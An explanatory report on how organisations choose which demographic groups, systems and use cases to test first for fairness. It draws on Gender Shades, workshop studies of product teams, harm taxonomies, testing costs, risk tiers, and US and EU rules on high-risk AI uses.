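# Choosing which groups and which AI systems to test for fairness first

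## Fairness testing by group, and why teams have to choose

AI systems often work better for some people than for others. A dictation program may transcribe one accent accurately but make many mistakes with another, and a face scanner at an office entrance may admit most employees but repeatedly reject a few. Testers usually look for such differences with a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for different groups instead of as one overall figure. A difference in performance between groups is called a performance disparity.

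Testing one AI system for fairness across two groups is manageable, but few organisations have so little to test. A large company may run dozens of systems, and the people they affect differ in age, language, skin tone and disability, among other things. The company has the time and data to test only a small share of the possible combinations of system and group, so someone has to decide which to test first, or teams will choose out of habit.

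### What an overall figure hides

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem using a test set of 100 data points, 90 from people in group A and 10 from people in group B. If the system gets all 90 right and all 10 wrong, its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero.

The 90% is a weighted average, 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0%, where the weights are each group's share of the test set. If group B made up only 1% of the test set, the same system would score 99%, and if the two groups were equal in size, it would score 50%. The overall figure therefore depends on who is in the test data, and it can stay high even when the system gets every case from a small group wrong.

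The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified people in photographs as male or female. It divided people by two factors, gender and skin type. A factor is a characteristic such as age, race, language or skin tone. Skin type was graded on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and the grades were then combined into "lighter" and "darker". People who share a value of one factor, such as women, form a group, and people who share values of two or more factors, such as darker-skinned women, form an intersectional group.

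The two existing photograph collections that they checked would not do, because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in the other. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The programs made these errors:

| People in the photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
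|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

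In the Face++ column, darker-skinned women account for nearly all of the 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people, while darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of all four intersectional groups. A tester who split the results by skin type alone would report that the program served darker-skinned people badly. Only a test that looked at skin type and gender together could find that the errors were concentrated among women.

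Differences in photo quality might have explained the gaps, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, where image quality was high and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The cause of the gaps is less certain because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, the study did not account for age, hairstyle, glasses or facial expression, any of which might correlate with gender or skin type.

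In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through newer versions of the three programs and found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps within seven months of the original test. The programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. Nobody had earlier figures for those two, so the comparison cannot prove that publicity caused the improvements, though it fits the suspicion that companies fix the problems somebody has measured.

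### The decisions behind a test

Barocas and colleagues discuss eleven decisions that shape a disaggregated evaluation. Some concern how to run a test well once the tester knows what to test. Others help determine which systems and which people to test first, and the last column marks those.

| Decision | Main options | Affects what comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that disparities exist or look for causes; explore or confirm | Yes |
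| Who tests | The people who build the system, or outsiders | Yes |
| When | Before or after release | No |
| Which system or component | The whole system, or one part of it | Yes |
| Where | In a laboratory, or where people use the system | No |
| Which factors and groups | Few or many; single-factor or intersectional | Yes |
| Which other influences to account for | Lighting, pose, hairstyle and the like | No |
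| Which data | Reuse, scrape from the web, draw on the system's own use, or collect afresh | Yes |
| Which performance measure | False positives, false negatives, word error rate and others | No |
| How to analyse the results | Plain comparison, or statistics that allow for chance | No |
| How much to publish | Anything from nothing to full data and code | No |

Choosing which system to test is harder than it looks in this list. Barocas and colleagues write for a tester who already has a system in view, and they mostly ask whether to test all of it or one component, such as the part of a speech recogniser that models sound. An organisation with many systems must first decide which ones to test and for which use case, meaning one purpose for which people use a system, in one setting. Suppose a company sells the same face-recognition software to run office doors and to help police search for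 suspects. At the door, an employee suffers when the software fails to recognise their face, whereas in a police search the person with most to lose is the one whom the software wrongly matches. A good result for the first use is weak evidence about the second, because the errors that matter, the cameras, the lighting and the people all differ.

The use case also determines whose experience counts. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews and workshops with ten product teams, each of which builds and maintains a particular AI system. It uses the term "direct stakeholder" for anyone who uses a system or is directly affected by someone else's use of it, by choice or not. Customers may or may not be direct stakeholders. One team's customers were companies that run money-transfer platforms, and the team built a fraud detector for them.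 A person whose transfer the detector wrongly flags is a direct stakeholder, even though they have bought nothing from the team and may never learn that the detector exists. A list of groups that starts from the customers can miss that person.

Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single-factor and intersectional groups, for the reason the Face++ figures illustrate, but they also say that a conclusive test is most feasible with a small number of groups. How many groups to test depends largely on the goal. An exploratory evaluation can cover many groups because it aims to show where disparities may lie, not to settle whether they exist. A confirmatory evaluation is designed in advance to give conclusive evidence about a stated disparity, so it needs enough data on every group and a way to rule out other explanations. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the famous disaggregated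 evaluations as exploratory.

The available data limit the options further, because teams cannot split results by group without demographic data, which are records of the groups that people belong to.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that third parties focus on prominent AI models. They are therefore unlikely to test an organisation's internal tools, such as one that screens invoices or sorts job applications. Third parties did report their evaluations in more detail than developers. The paper compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models against 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, and scored each for detail from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough to understand what the evaluators did). Averaged over seven topics, including bias and performance disparities, developers scored 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part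 of the gap arises because third-party papers were included only if they evaluated something, while developers' reports were included because they accompanied a new model. Developers may also run tests without publishing the results.

### Counting the possible tests

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the options outrun any budget. The figures here are invented. Take six factors, say age, gender, skin tone, first language, disability and income, and divide each into five groups. (The dividing is itself a choice: Madaio and colleagues give the example of a team that splits age into under 18, 18 to 65 and over 65.)

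- One factor at a time gives 6 × 5 = 30 groups.
- Two factors at a time gives 15 possible pairs of factors, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so 375 intersectional groups.
- All six factors together give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 combinations.

Suppose the organisation has twelve systems with three uses each, which makes 36 use cases. If it tests only the 30 single-factor groups and the 375 pairs, leaving out the full combinations, it needs 405 × 36 = 14,580 results. At 200 labelled examples per result, it needs 2,916,000 examples. The figure of 200 is illustrative; the number a test needs depends on how small a disparity it has to detect.

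This total assumes fresh examples for every result, but a careful tester can use far fewer by counting each person in several groups. One person belongs to six single-factor groups and fifteen pairs. In a perfectly even sample, 5,000 people per use case would put 200 in every pair, and 36 such samples come to 180,000 people. But the tester would need to know all six facts about each person, and real populations are never that even. If one pair makes up 1% of a system's users, a random sample would need about 20,000 people to include 200 from that pair on average. Counting people more than once doesn't help with the full combinations, because each person falls into exactly one. Testing every full combination would take 3,125,000 examples for a single use case.

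Even if the data were free, somebody would have to read 14,580 results and decide which ones to act on. Reporting false positives and false negatives separately doubles that number. A new version of a system puts all of its old results in doubt.

So every organisation of any size tests only some groups and AI systems. It may choose them by stated criteria, but often the choice depends on which data and customers are easiest to reach.

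### Harms that accuracy does not measure

Performance disparities are only one kind of harm, so a system can be harmful even when a test finds no disparities. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the test data represent the population well but reflect real-world disparities. Suppose a hospital has long recorded less illness among poorer patients because they saw doctors less often. A program could predict those records equally well for rich and poor patients and still direct too little care to the poor.

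*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts harms into five kinds. Quality-of-service harms include performance disparities. Allocative harms are losses of resources or opportunities, such as being refused a loan. Representational harms arise from the way a system portrays a group. The other two kinds concern relations between people and effects on society at large. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates three representational harms that language-generating systems can produce. Stereotyping output presents a group's members as sharing a trait that distinguishes them from everyone else and makes them genuine members. It can be flattering. Demeaning output sets a group apart and lowers its status, without claiming who counts as a genuine member. Erasing output denies or flattens socially important differences,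 for example by asserting that bisexuality is not real.

A request for a story or a portrait has no single right answer, so testers cannot use an error rate. Instead, they count how often each group appears in a set of generated images, for example, or which group a model picks to fill a blank in a sentence. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 published measures related to AI ethics and assigned 198 to allocative harm, 104 to representational harm and 53 to quality of service. These categories overlap, since the sorting followed each paper's own framing and similar measures appear in more than one category. The search also mostly ended in 2023, and the balance of harms has been shifting since then. According to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), representational harms were far less prevalent than allocative harms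 until recently, but generative AI is changing that fast.

Teams still have to choose which groups to test for. Researchers have applied the two factors from Gender Shades to image generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, covers one model from Google and one from OpenAI. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models for stereotypes on nine factors, including caste, accent and country. It uses about 45,000 prompts, made by inserting the names of groups into templates. Templates make this sort of test easy to produce, but a prompt that mentions a caste doesn't measure how well the model serves people who belong to it.

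Kumar and colleagues found the strongest stereotyping on the factors with the fewest published tests. They conclude that developers' efforts depend more on which tests are available than on how severe the harm is. If so, the pattern seen with Amazon and Kairos would apply to neglected groups as well as neglected companies. However, the evidence is a correlation across nine factors, and it comes from a vendor, Enkrypt AI. Caste stereotypes may just be more common in the models' training text. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to publish a widely used test for caste and measure stereotyping again after developers had responded to it.

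## How teams choose when they have no agreed criteria

When an organisation sets no criteria, each product team has to decide which groups to test for. Madaio and colleagues observed this decision by asking each team to plan a disaggregated evaluation of its own system and then say which groups it would test first.

The 33 participants came from ten teams at three technology companies. A product manager from each team first gave a 30- to 60-minute interview about how the team worked and what it had done about fairness. Seven of the ten teams then completed two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart. Six of the seven made language products, including a chatbot, a text predictor, a meeting summariser and a tool that picks out skills from résumés. The seventh built the fraud detector for money-transfer companies.

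The researchers adapted the workshop exercises from Barocas and colleagues' list of decisions. Each team named the direct stakeholders most likely to get poor results, and then the groups among them most at risk. Every team named far more people than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked each team how it would prioritise them. This question prompted more discussion than any other part of the workshops, and participants agreed on little. The researchers had encouraged the teams to keep planning between the two workshops, but none had discussed these topics again, so they were mostly thinking aloud.

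Participants fell back on four rules of thumb. They considered how severe the harm seemed, how easy it would be to get data or fix the problem, how badly the company's reputation might suffer, and what customers and markets needed.

### How bad the harm seems

Several participants wanted to start with the people who would suffer the worst harm. A rough guess can be enough for this when the differences are large, since a frozen money transfer is plainly worse than a clumsy word suggestion. But the teams rarely spoke to the people they were guessing about. Many had no process for asking direct stakeholders what had gone wrong for them, so a manager on the text-prediction team proposed using "perceived severity" as a stand-in. A member of the chatbot team pointed out that the scale of an impact is hard to know without measuring it. This makes the approach circular, because the team wants the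 ranking in order to decide what to measure.

An applied scientist on the text-prediction team suggested multiplying the harm to a group by its share of users. This tends to rank large groups above small ones that fare worse, and a member of the meeting-summary team asked how to balance group size against severity of harm. The applied scientist also wanted to count harm that accumulates. A text predictor that suggests the wrong pronoun does little damage once, but some users may see the mistake every day, and a score for a single incident would leave out the repeated harm.

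Guesses about harm also depend on which examples people have in mind. In the experiment reported in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), practitioners listed possible harms, read either ordinary or vivid stories about AI harms, and then listed harms again. Those who read the vivid stories spent much longer on the task and named more new kinds of harm. So a team may leave a harm off its list because nobody on the team has heard a memorable story about it. Vivid stories don't necessarily improve the ranking, though, because they may make a rare harm seem common.

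### What is easy to test or fix

On the résumé team, one participant gave the highest priority to people who dictate their résumés, because the team was already working with an accessibility group. Three of the seven teams discussed prioritising problems by how easy they were to fix. A manager on the text-prediction team said that the team sometimes did this, and gave British English as an example of something it had been able to address quickly.

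Madaio and colleagues object that speakers of British English are unlikely to get especially bad results and are not a group that AI systems or society usually marginalise. The manager who gave the example struggled with the same problem later in the workshop.

Ease is still a legitimate consideration, but a team that chooses by ease alone never weighs the time a test takes against its chance of finding a serious disparity. In an invented example, a team can test British English in one week, with a 5% chance of finding one. A test for speakers of African American English has a 60% chance but takes six weeks, because the team has to collect the text. That is 10% per week of work, compared with 5% for British English, so the harder test is the better use of the time. If collecting the text took the harder test to fifteen weeks, its chance per week would fall to 4% and the British English test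 would be slightly better, provided that both disparities would do equal harm.

Ease of repair is a weaker reason to test something first than ease of testing. A test is worth running even if the team cannot fix the disparity it finds, because the team can still warn users, restrict the product or withdraw it.

Engineers who build recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products a person sees, describe a similar habit. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 of them at seven very large companies. Each company had a central team that advised on fairness, and most of the engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. One said they would normally just remove a single input from the model if advised to, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Yan and colleagues conclude that engineers end up solving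 the easy issues and neglecting others that may be more serious.

The résumé team's choice shows that an easy test can also be important. People who dictate may well get worse results from a tool built around typed text, and the team could reach them because someone in the company was already in contact with them. Whether choosing the easiest test helps or harms disadvantaged groups therefore depends a good deal on whom the organisation already works with.

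### What would make the company look bad

Many teams asked what it would mean for the company if a particular group got poor results. One manager suggested imagining the result as a newspaper headline. A developer on a chatbot team wanted to catch offensive replies before users could post them online and make them go viral.

The applied scientist on the text-prediction team applied this rule to British English by asking whether poor service for its speakers would do high, medium or low damage to the company's public image. The scientist thought speakers of African American English belonged in a higher category, because of both the harm to them and the publicity. So within one team, choosing by ease favoured British English, while choosing by reputation favoured African American English, whose speakers language products have often served badly. This helps explain why participants agreed on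 so little.

Fear of bad publicity can lead companies to improve their systems, as the improvements that followed Gender Shades suggest. A manager with no training in fairness can also picture a bad headline, so a team may find it easier to get time for a test by pointing to that risk than by making any other argument.

This rule depends on somebody making the failure public. Madaio and colleagues argue that it favours groups who use social media and can draw attention to their complaints. Someone who has never heard of the fraud detector cannot complain online that it blocks people like them more often. In Gender Shades, two researchers were able to publicise the problem because they could run the programs themselves, but few outsiders can do that with a fraud detector.

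The rule also makes teams focus on past failures. One participant called the approach "reflexive and reactive". Participants mentioned competitors' failures and Amazon's recruitment tool, which discriminated against female applicants. Such cases are useful warnings for anyone building a similar product, but they come from systems that were already built and often released, and they don't help with groups whose problems have not yet reached the news.

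### What customers and markets want

The fraud-detection team had to satisfy three parties: its customers, the local government auditors who checked the transactions, and the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag. Those concerned with catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, while the commercial side wanted a more flexible one that did not label almost every client a fraudster. One team member said the dispute came close to "a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the commercial side.

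This was an argument about which errors to count in the system's overall performance, and no one was discussing groups at the time. It matters here because nobody in the discussion spoke for the people whose transfers the system might block. The commercial side wanted fewer flags, which would have suited many of those people. But a system can flag fewer people overall and still flag one nationality far more often than another, and no customer had a reason to ask about that. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not settle on a performance measure without going back to its stakeholders.

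A manager on the text-prediction team warned that a company that calls itself "customer obsessed" shouldn't simply ask its customers what they want if 99% of them are white men in corporate jobs.

Market priorities shape the choice even before a team hears from customers. On almost every team, participants said their company ranked markets in tiers to decide where to launch first. The text-prediction team usually began with English in the United States and Canada, then moved on to the company's Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 languages, mostly in order of business opportunity. The manager worried that speakers of a Tier 3 language who get a useful feature two years late fall further behind people who were already more productive.

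That argument is about access to the product, and it assumes that the product makes people more productive. Fairness testing is a separate issue, because people who don't yet have the product can't be harmed by its mistakes. Testing English first does them no harm as long as the company also tests their language before launching there. According to the participants, however, launches did not seem to depend on disaggregated evaluations. A manager on the text-summary team said that the team was expected to support every language and place at once, and to ship faster. Madaio and colleagues cite Facebook as an example of what can result. Leaked documents showed that its hate speech detection system failed disproportionately in languages other than English.

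A market tier is also a crude way to choose groups. It covers a country or a language, and the people within it differ in age, dialect, disability and much else. A team that has tested "Spanish" may have tested only the Spanish spoken by office workers in Madrid. People in different places face different kinds of disadvantage, so a list of groups that makes sense in the United States may leave out the ones that matter most in India.

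Teams have some reason to put paying customers and the largest market first. Customers pay for the product and any testing of it, and a failure in the largest market would often affect the most people. Launching in one market at a time could also help a team test properly in one place and apply what it learned in the next, but only if the company let the results delay a launch.

### Filling the gaps from inside the company

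Participants knew they lacked information about the people affected. A manager on the text-prediction team wanted advice from experts on harms to non-binary people and to speakers of underrepresented dialects, including people with direct experience of those harms. But the teams usually dealt only with customers and users, and many consulted users only for feedback on the product. So they relied on their own members' experience. The same manager admitted that this guided which problems the team found, and that customers might be suffering harms the team hadn't noticed.

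Some evidence suggests that AI practitioners are a poor stand-in for the public. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. One of those studies compared practitioners with a representative sample of the US population and found that the public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than practitioners did. The study compared broad values, so it doesn't show that practitioners would pick the wrong groups to test, but it does suggest that a team should be wary of assuming that other people share its concerns.

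Privacy rules prevented the teams from accessing demographic data, and several participants did not know of any approved way to collect it. Three teams were using or considering data from their own colleagues, who could agree to share both their writing and their demographic details. Participants recognized the drawback that most of this data would be in English and come from people who type and talk like the people building the system.

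Colleagues' data can still reveal problems, but it is weak evidence that there are none. If a meeting summariser garbles what employees with a certain accent say, the team has found, with little effort, a problem worth pursuing. If it works well for every employee who volunteers, the team has learned very little about customers who are older, less educated or less fluent in English than its staff. The team may then stop testing too soon because the result was good.

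### Do these rules make inequality worse?

Madaio and colleagues conclude that the four rules "may compound existing inequities", despite the teams' good intentions. The argument is strongest for the rules based on ease and on customers. Groups who already have money and attention from technology companies tend to have more data on file and more buying power, so these rules tend to put them first. The reputation rule similarly favors groups who can make themselves heard, although outside researchers or journalists can speak up for a group that can't. Perceived severity doesn't inherently favor any group. Teams that judge severity without enough knowledge can overestimate or underestimate the harm to any group, though a team made up mostly of similar people will probably miss harms to people unlike themselves.

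The study did not measure any of these effects. The teams planned evaluations but did not run them during the workshops, so they could not have found or fixed any disparities. The paper does not list which groups each team finally chose or which rule decided the choice. It also has no comparison with what the teams would have done without the four rules, so we cannot tell whether the rules make matters worse. If the teams would otherwise have done no testing, even a test of British English is a small gain.

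Whether testing the easiest group first compounds an inequity also depends on what "compound" means. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a text predictor's suggestions are right 90% of the time for American English, 87% for British English and 75% for African American English. The team tests British English first, because it is easy, and raises its figure to 90%. Nobody is worse off, but the gap between speakers of British and African American English has grown from 12 percentage points to 15, and it will stay there if the team runs out of time. Someone who cares about the gap can say that the order of the tests compounded an inequity, while someone who cares only about how well each group fares can object only that the team wasted an opportunity.

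The claim is plausible for the rules about ease and customers, but unproven for all four. Two of the study's own examples count against it. One team chose people who dictate because of ease, and another chose speakers of African American English because of reputation.

The sample is another reason to treat the findings with care. The researchers recruited through direct emails and message boards about AI fairness, and asked participants to pass the invitation on, so they probably reached people who were more interested in the subject than most. If anything, this makes the findings more worrying, because less interested teams are unlikely to choose more carefully. The other limits could bias the results either way. Six of the seven workshop teams made language products, which probably explains why dialects and language tiers came up so often, and a team building a medical scanner might well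 reason differently. All of the teams took part voluntarily. An organisation that required fairness tests might already have rules for choosing, or might have taught its staff to give more polished answers. The researchers also did not follow up to see what the teams did.

Participants did not defend the four rules as good policy. Several wanted the company to give them a list of groups to consider, and some complained that managers would not fund a test until they saw evidence of the harm it was meant to find.

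### What has changed since the workshops

Fairness testing has become more organised, at least in some companies. Deng and colleagues covered research from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and the rest had often done so in response to a public incident or because one person on the team cared. In studies from 2023 onwards, many participants describe established procedures inside their companies. Some have built dedicated testing pipelines, and some now consider possible harms to marginalised groups while still defining the problem the system should solve.

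Part of this change may reflect whom the researchers interviewed. Some of the later evidence comes from practitioners who specialise in fairness, who would naturally have more procedures to describe. Surveys have a similar weakness. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) combined interviews covering 25 product teams with a survey of 267 practitioners. In a comparable survey by other researchers in 2024, a larger share of respondents called fairness important, but the two samples differed. A study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 offers a cleaner comparison. They had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but attitudes could change in this way without any change in what teams test.

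Teams also talk to users more than they used to. Since 2023, researchers have documented companies that involve users in testing and use complaints in their internal audits. Most of this contact goes through staff who research users' needs, and it tends to come after the main features are complete. Complaints provide useful information about harm, but they have the same bias as headlines because they come from people who know that something went wrong and expect someone to listen.

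Teams that test more formally don't necessarily choose groups more carefully. Deng and colleagues describe pipelines, software toolkits and specialist jobs, but report little about how teams decide which groups to test. Most of the underlying research relies on what practitioners say about their work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people as they work. Most of the studies concern older, predictive systems, and little of the research is specifically about generative AI. Two people worked on both the review and the workshop study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

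*I think this is fair* (2025) comes closer to observing the decision itself. The study examined how stakeholders judge an AI system's fairness when they can inspect its results for attributes such as gender. However, these stakeholders were assessing a finished model, whereas a product team must also consider its budget, deadline and customers.

Teams are still short of time and staff. More than 120 of the studies in the review report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Some companies now have dedicated responsible-AI jobs, which mainly the most recent studies mention, but far more people still build the systems than check them. Practitioners describe tests so rushed that they are superficial, and start-ups have even less time than large companies.

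Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers, all of whom spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness. Some had thousands of groups to consider. In a 40-hour week, 10% is four hours, or about 14 seconds for each of a thousand groups. One engineer said that there was no convincing standard procedure for trade-offs between groups. Another explained the lack of time by saying that the harm done by a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'", so perceived severity can also be a reason to do little testing of any kind. The paper appeared in 2025, but the interviews took place in 2022, roughly the same period as the workshops, so they cannot show whether things have improved since.

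More recent evidence is less encouraging than the review. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in their recruitment messages, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Sixteen of the 26 put adding missing features ahead of fairness, and only five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight. Sixteen also left fairness out when they weighed performance, ease of use and deadlines. Eleven said they used ordinary measures such as accuracy instead of a fairness test, although these can hide disparities.

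A small interview study cannot show how common these attitudes are across the industry, and many of the participants were researchers, who may have had no product to release. But the contrast with the review is to be expected if formal testing has spread mainly among large companies and specialists. In that case, many teams elsewhere have not yet started choosing which groups to test first.

For several participants, whether they would test at all depended on the client. One said that fairness would lose its priority unless somebody made it an explicit requirement for the product. Another called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Deng and colleagues also found that teams got more support for explaining their systems' decisions once customers asked for it. When clients don't ask for fairness, some practitioners still tell them what is missing. One practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues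 would meet the deadline and tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained unresolved.

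## Choosing which systems and uses to test first

Each workshop team had only one system to consider. An organisation with dozens must also choose which to test first, and a "system" can mean a model, a product or a use case.

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a language model that continues a piece of text. A product is what a team builds around a model by adding instructions, filters, a screen to type into and often other models. One product may have several use cases. Testing the model, the product or a use case gives only partial evidence about the other two.

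### One model, twelve products

Suppose the twelve systems in the earlier example, with three uses each, are all products built on the same language model. Testing the model once for each of the 30 single-factor groups would take 30 results, while testing all 36 uses for the same groups would take 1,080, so evaluators may be inclined to test only the model.

For some questions, testing the underlying model is enough. If the model can barely read Yoruba, every product built on it will have the same weakness, and twelve teams can learn this from one test. A good result is much less useful, because the model may behave differently when a product sends it text unlike that in the test.

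*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) measured how much toxicity and stereotyping vary with the prompts by running five language models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 responses for each pairing. When GPT-4o continued phrases chosen to provoke it, a classifier rated 18.1% of the responses toxic. The rate was 0.3% for harmless phrases from the same collection and rounded to zero for summaries of conversations. A stereotype classifier, however, flagged 8.9% of the summaries, compared with 2.9% of the responses to harmless phrases. A team that used the provocative phrases to judge a summariser would have worried about toxicity, even though the summaries were almost never toxic.

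The ranking of the models also changed with the task. GPT-4o had the lowest stereotyping rate of the five models on the provocative phrases but tied for the highest on summaries.

Bouchard concludes that results consistently vary more between sets of prompts than between models, but the toxicity figures don't fully support this. On the provocative phrases, the five models' figures ranged from 18% to 65%, a wider spread than GPT-4o showed across all five sets. The choice of model matters too, so it is sensible to compare candidates on the same prompts before buying one, provided the prompts resemble the intended use.

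A product can have faults that testing its main model alone would miss. Face identification, for example, only works once another program has detected a face, as Barocas and colleagues point out. If testers use only photographs in which the detector succeeded, they miss everyone whose face it failed to find. Similarly, a meeting summariser may rely on a speech recogniser to produce the transcript that its language model summarises. Tests that use accurate transcripts will miss any errors the recogniser makes with certain accents. To find the faulty part, testers can hold some of the input constant. In one study that Barocas and colleagues describe, Black and white speakers read the same words aloud, so the higher error rates for Black speakers pointed to the component that models sound.

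Finally, people act on a product's output. Bouchard defines a use case more narrowly than this report does, as a model plus a population of prompts, which leaves out what happens to the output. For example, two products could send the same CVs to the same model, one to help applicants improve their CVs and the other to reject applicants.

| Question | Where to test it |
|---|---|
| Can the model read Yoruba? | Once, on the model |
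| Does it write slurs when provoked? | On the model, then in each product that adds its own instructions or filters |
| Does the summariser mishear some accents? | On the whole product, including the speech recogniser |
| Do recruiters who see the ranking interview fewer women? | In the use itself |

### Sorting uses into tiers

Since the use matters so much, an organisation's list of what it might test should have a line for each use, including uses of products it has bought. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to list their AI use cases at least once a year and publish the list. OMB's definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company that copied this definition could easily overlook a meeting summariser added in an update to its office software.

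The next step is to ask a few screening questions about each use:

- Does it affect access to jobs, credit, care or liberty, or to something of similar importance?
- Can the person affected contest the decision, and does a successful challenge undo the harm?
- Does a person review the output before it takes effect?

The answers place each use in a tier, and the tier determines how deeply the organisation tests that use. The examples below apply the questions to three invented systems.

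| | CV screener | Fraud detector | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 50,000 applicants a year | Holders of 2 million accounts | 5 million users |
| Important access at stake? | Yes, jobs | Yes, people's own money | Not in ordinary use |
| Can people contest and reverse it? | Rarely, and the job may be gone | Yes, but only after the freeze | Yes, by correcting the summary |
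| Does a person review it first? | Only applicants near the top | No | Often, if participants read it |
| Tier | Top | Top | Bottom |

The fraud detector shows why the first question needs its last few words. Someone whose bank account is frozen may miss the rent. But if the question listed only jobs, loans, medical treatment and prison, a literal reader would put the detector in a low tier. Being able to appeal helps, but the rent may be due before a ten-day appeal is over.

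Human review deserves the least weight of the three. A recruiter who reads only the 50 highest-ranked CVs never sees the candidates the system wrongly ranked lower. OMB says that a use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In its worked examples for employment, the European Commission similarly treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. Review should move a use down a tier only if the reviewer sees the people the system turned down and sometimes changes the outcome.

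The summariser's place in the testing order depends entirely on its ordinary use. If managers start using it to summarise job interviews and compare candidates by those summaries, that use should get the same priority as the CV screener. The product hasn't changed, and its developers may not know about the new use.

The amount of testing for each tier is a matter of judgement. A reasonable scheme would give the top tier a confirmatory evaluation for a few groups before release, exploratory tests for more groups, and monitoring after release. The middle tier, which might include a chatbot that explains loan conditions, would get an exploratory evaluation. The bottom tier would rely on the shared test of the model, a brief check of the product, and a way for users to report problems.

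Matching the length of the test to the tier can save a lot of work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6 of the 36 use cases are in the top tier and take five weeks each to test, 10 are in the middle tier and take one week each, and 20 are in the bottom tier and take half a day each. The total is 30 + 10 + 2 = 42 weeks, compared with 180 weeks if all 36 got the full test.

Tiers don't fully determine which system to test first. The CV screener and the fraud detector are both in the top tier, so a team with time to test only one needs a finer comparison, such as a numerical score for harm.

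Product teams also have a reason to understate risk when they answer the questions, since a lower tier means less work. OMB's rules make this harder to hide. Some categories of use count as high-impact by default, and an official who thinks a particular use is an exception must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must then publish a summary. Companies can do something similar by having someone outside the team approve every exemption, perhaps as part of an impact assessment like the one Microsoft uses.

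### What the law puts in the top tier

Laws have begun to sort AI uses in much the same way. An organisation should know which of its uses fall in a legal category, though the law doesn't necessarily require a fairness test for them.

#### The European Union

*Annex III* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists most of the uses that the EU classes as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the annex's eight areas, which include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas can be high-risk under the annex only if it serves a purpose named for that area. The EU also classes AI as high-risk in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as some medical devices.

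The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. So a private employer could keep using an unchanged CV screener from 2026 for years without having to meet these duties.

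In the Commission's examples, a system's risk category depends on how it is used. Ranking applicants is high-risk, but filing their CVs in a searchable database, scheduling their interviews and helping them tailor a CV to a vacancy are not. The résumé tool from the workshops could be in either category, depending on whether recruiters used the skills it found to filter people out.

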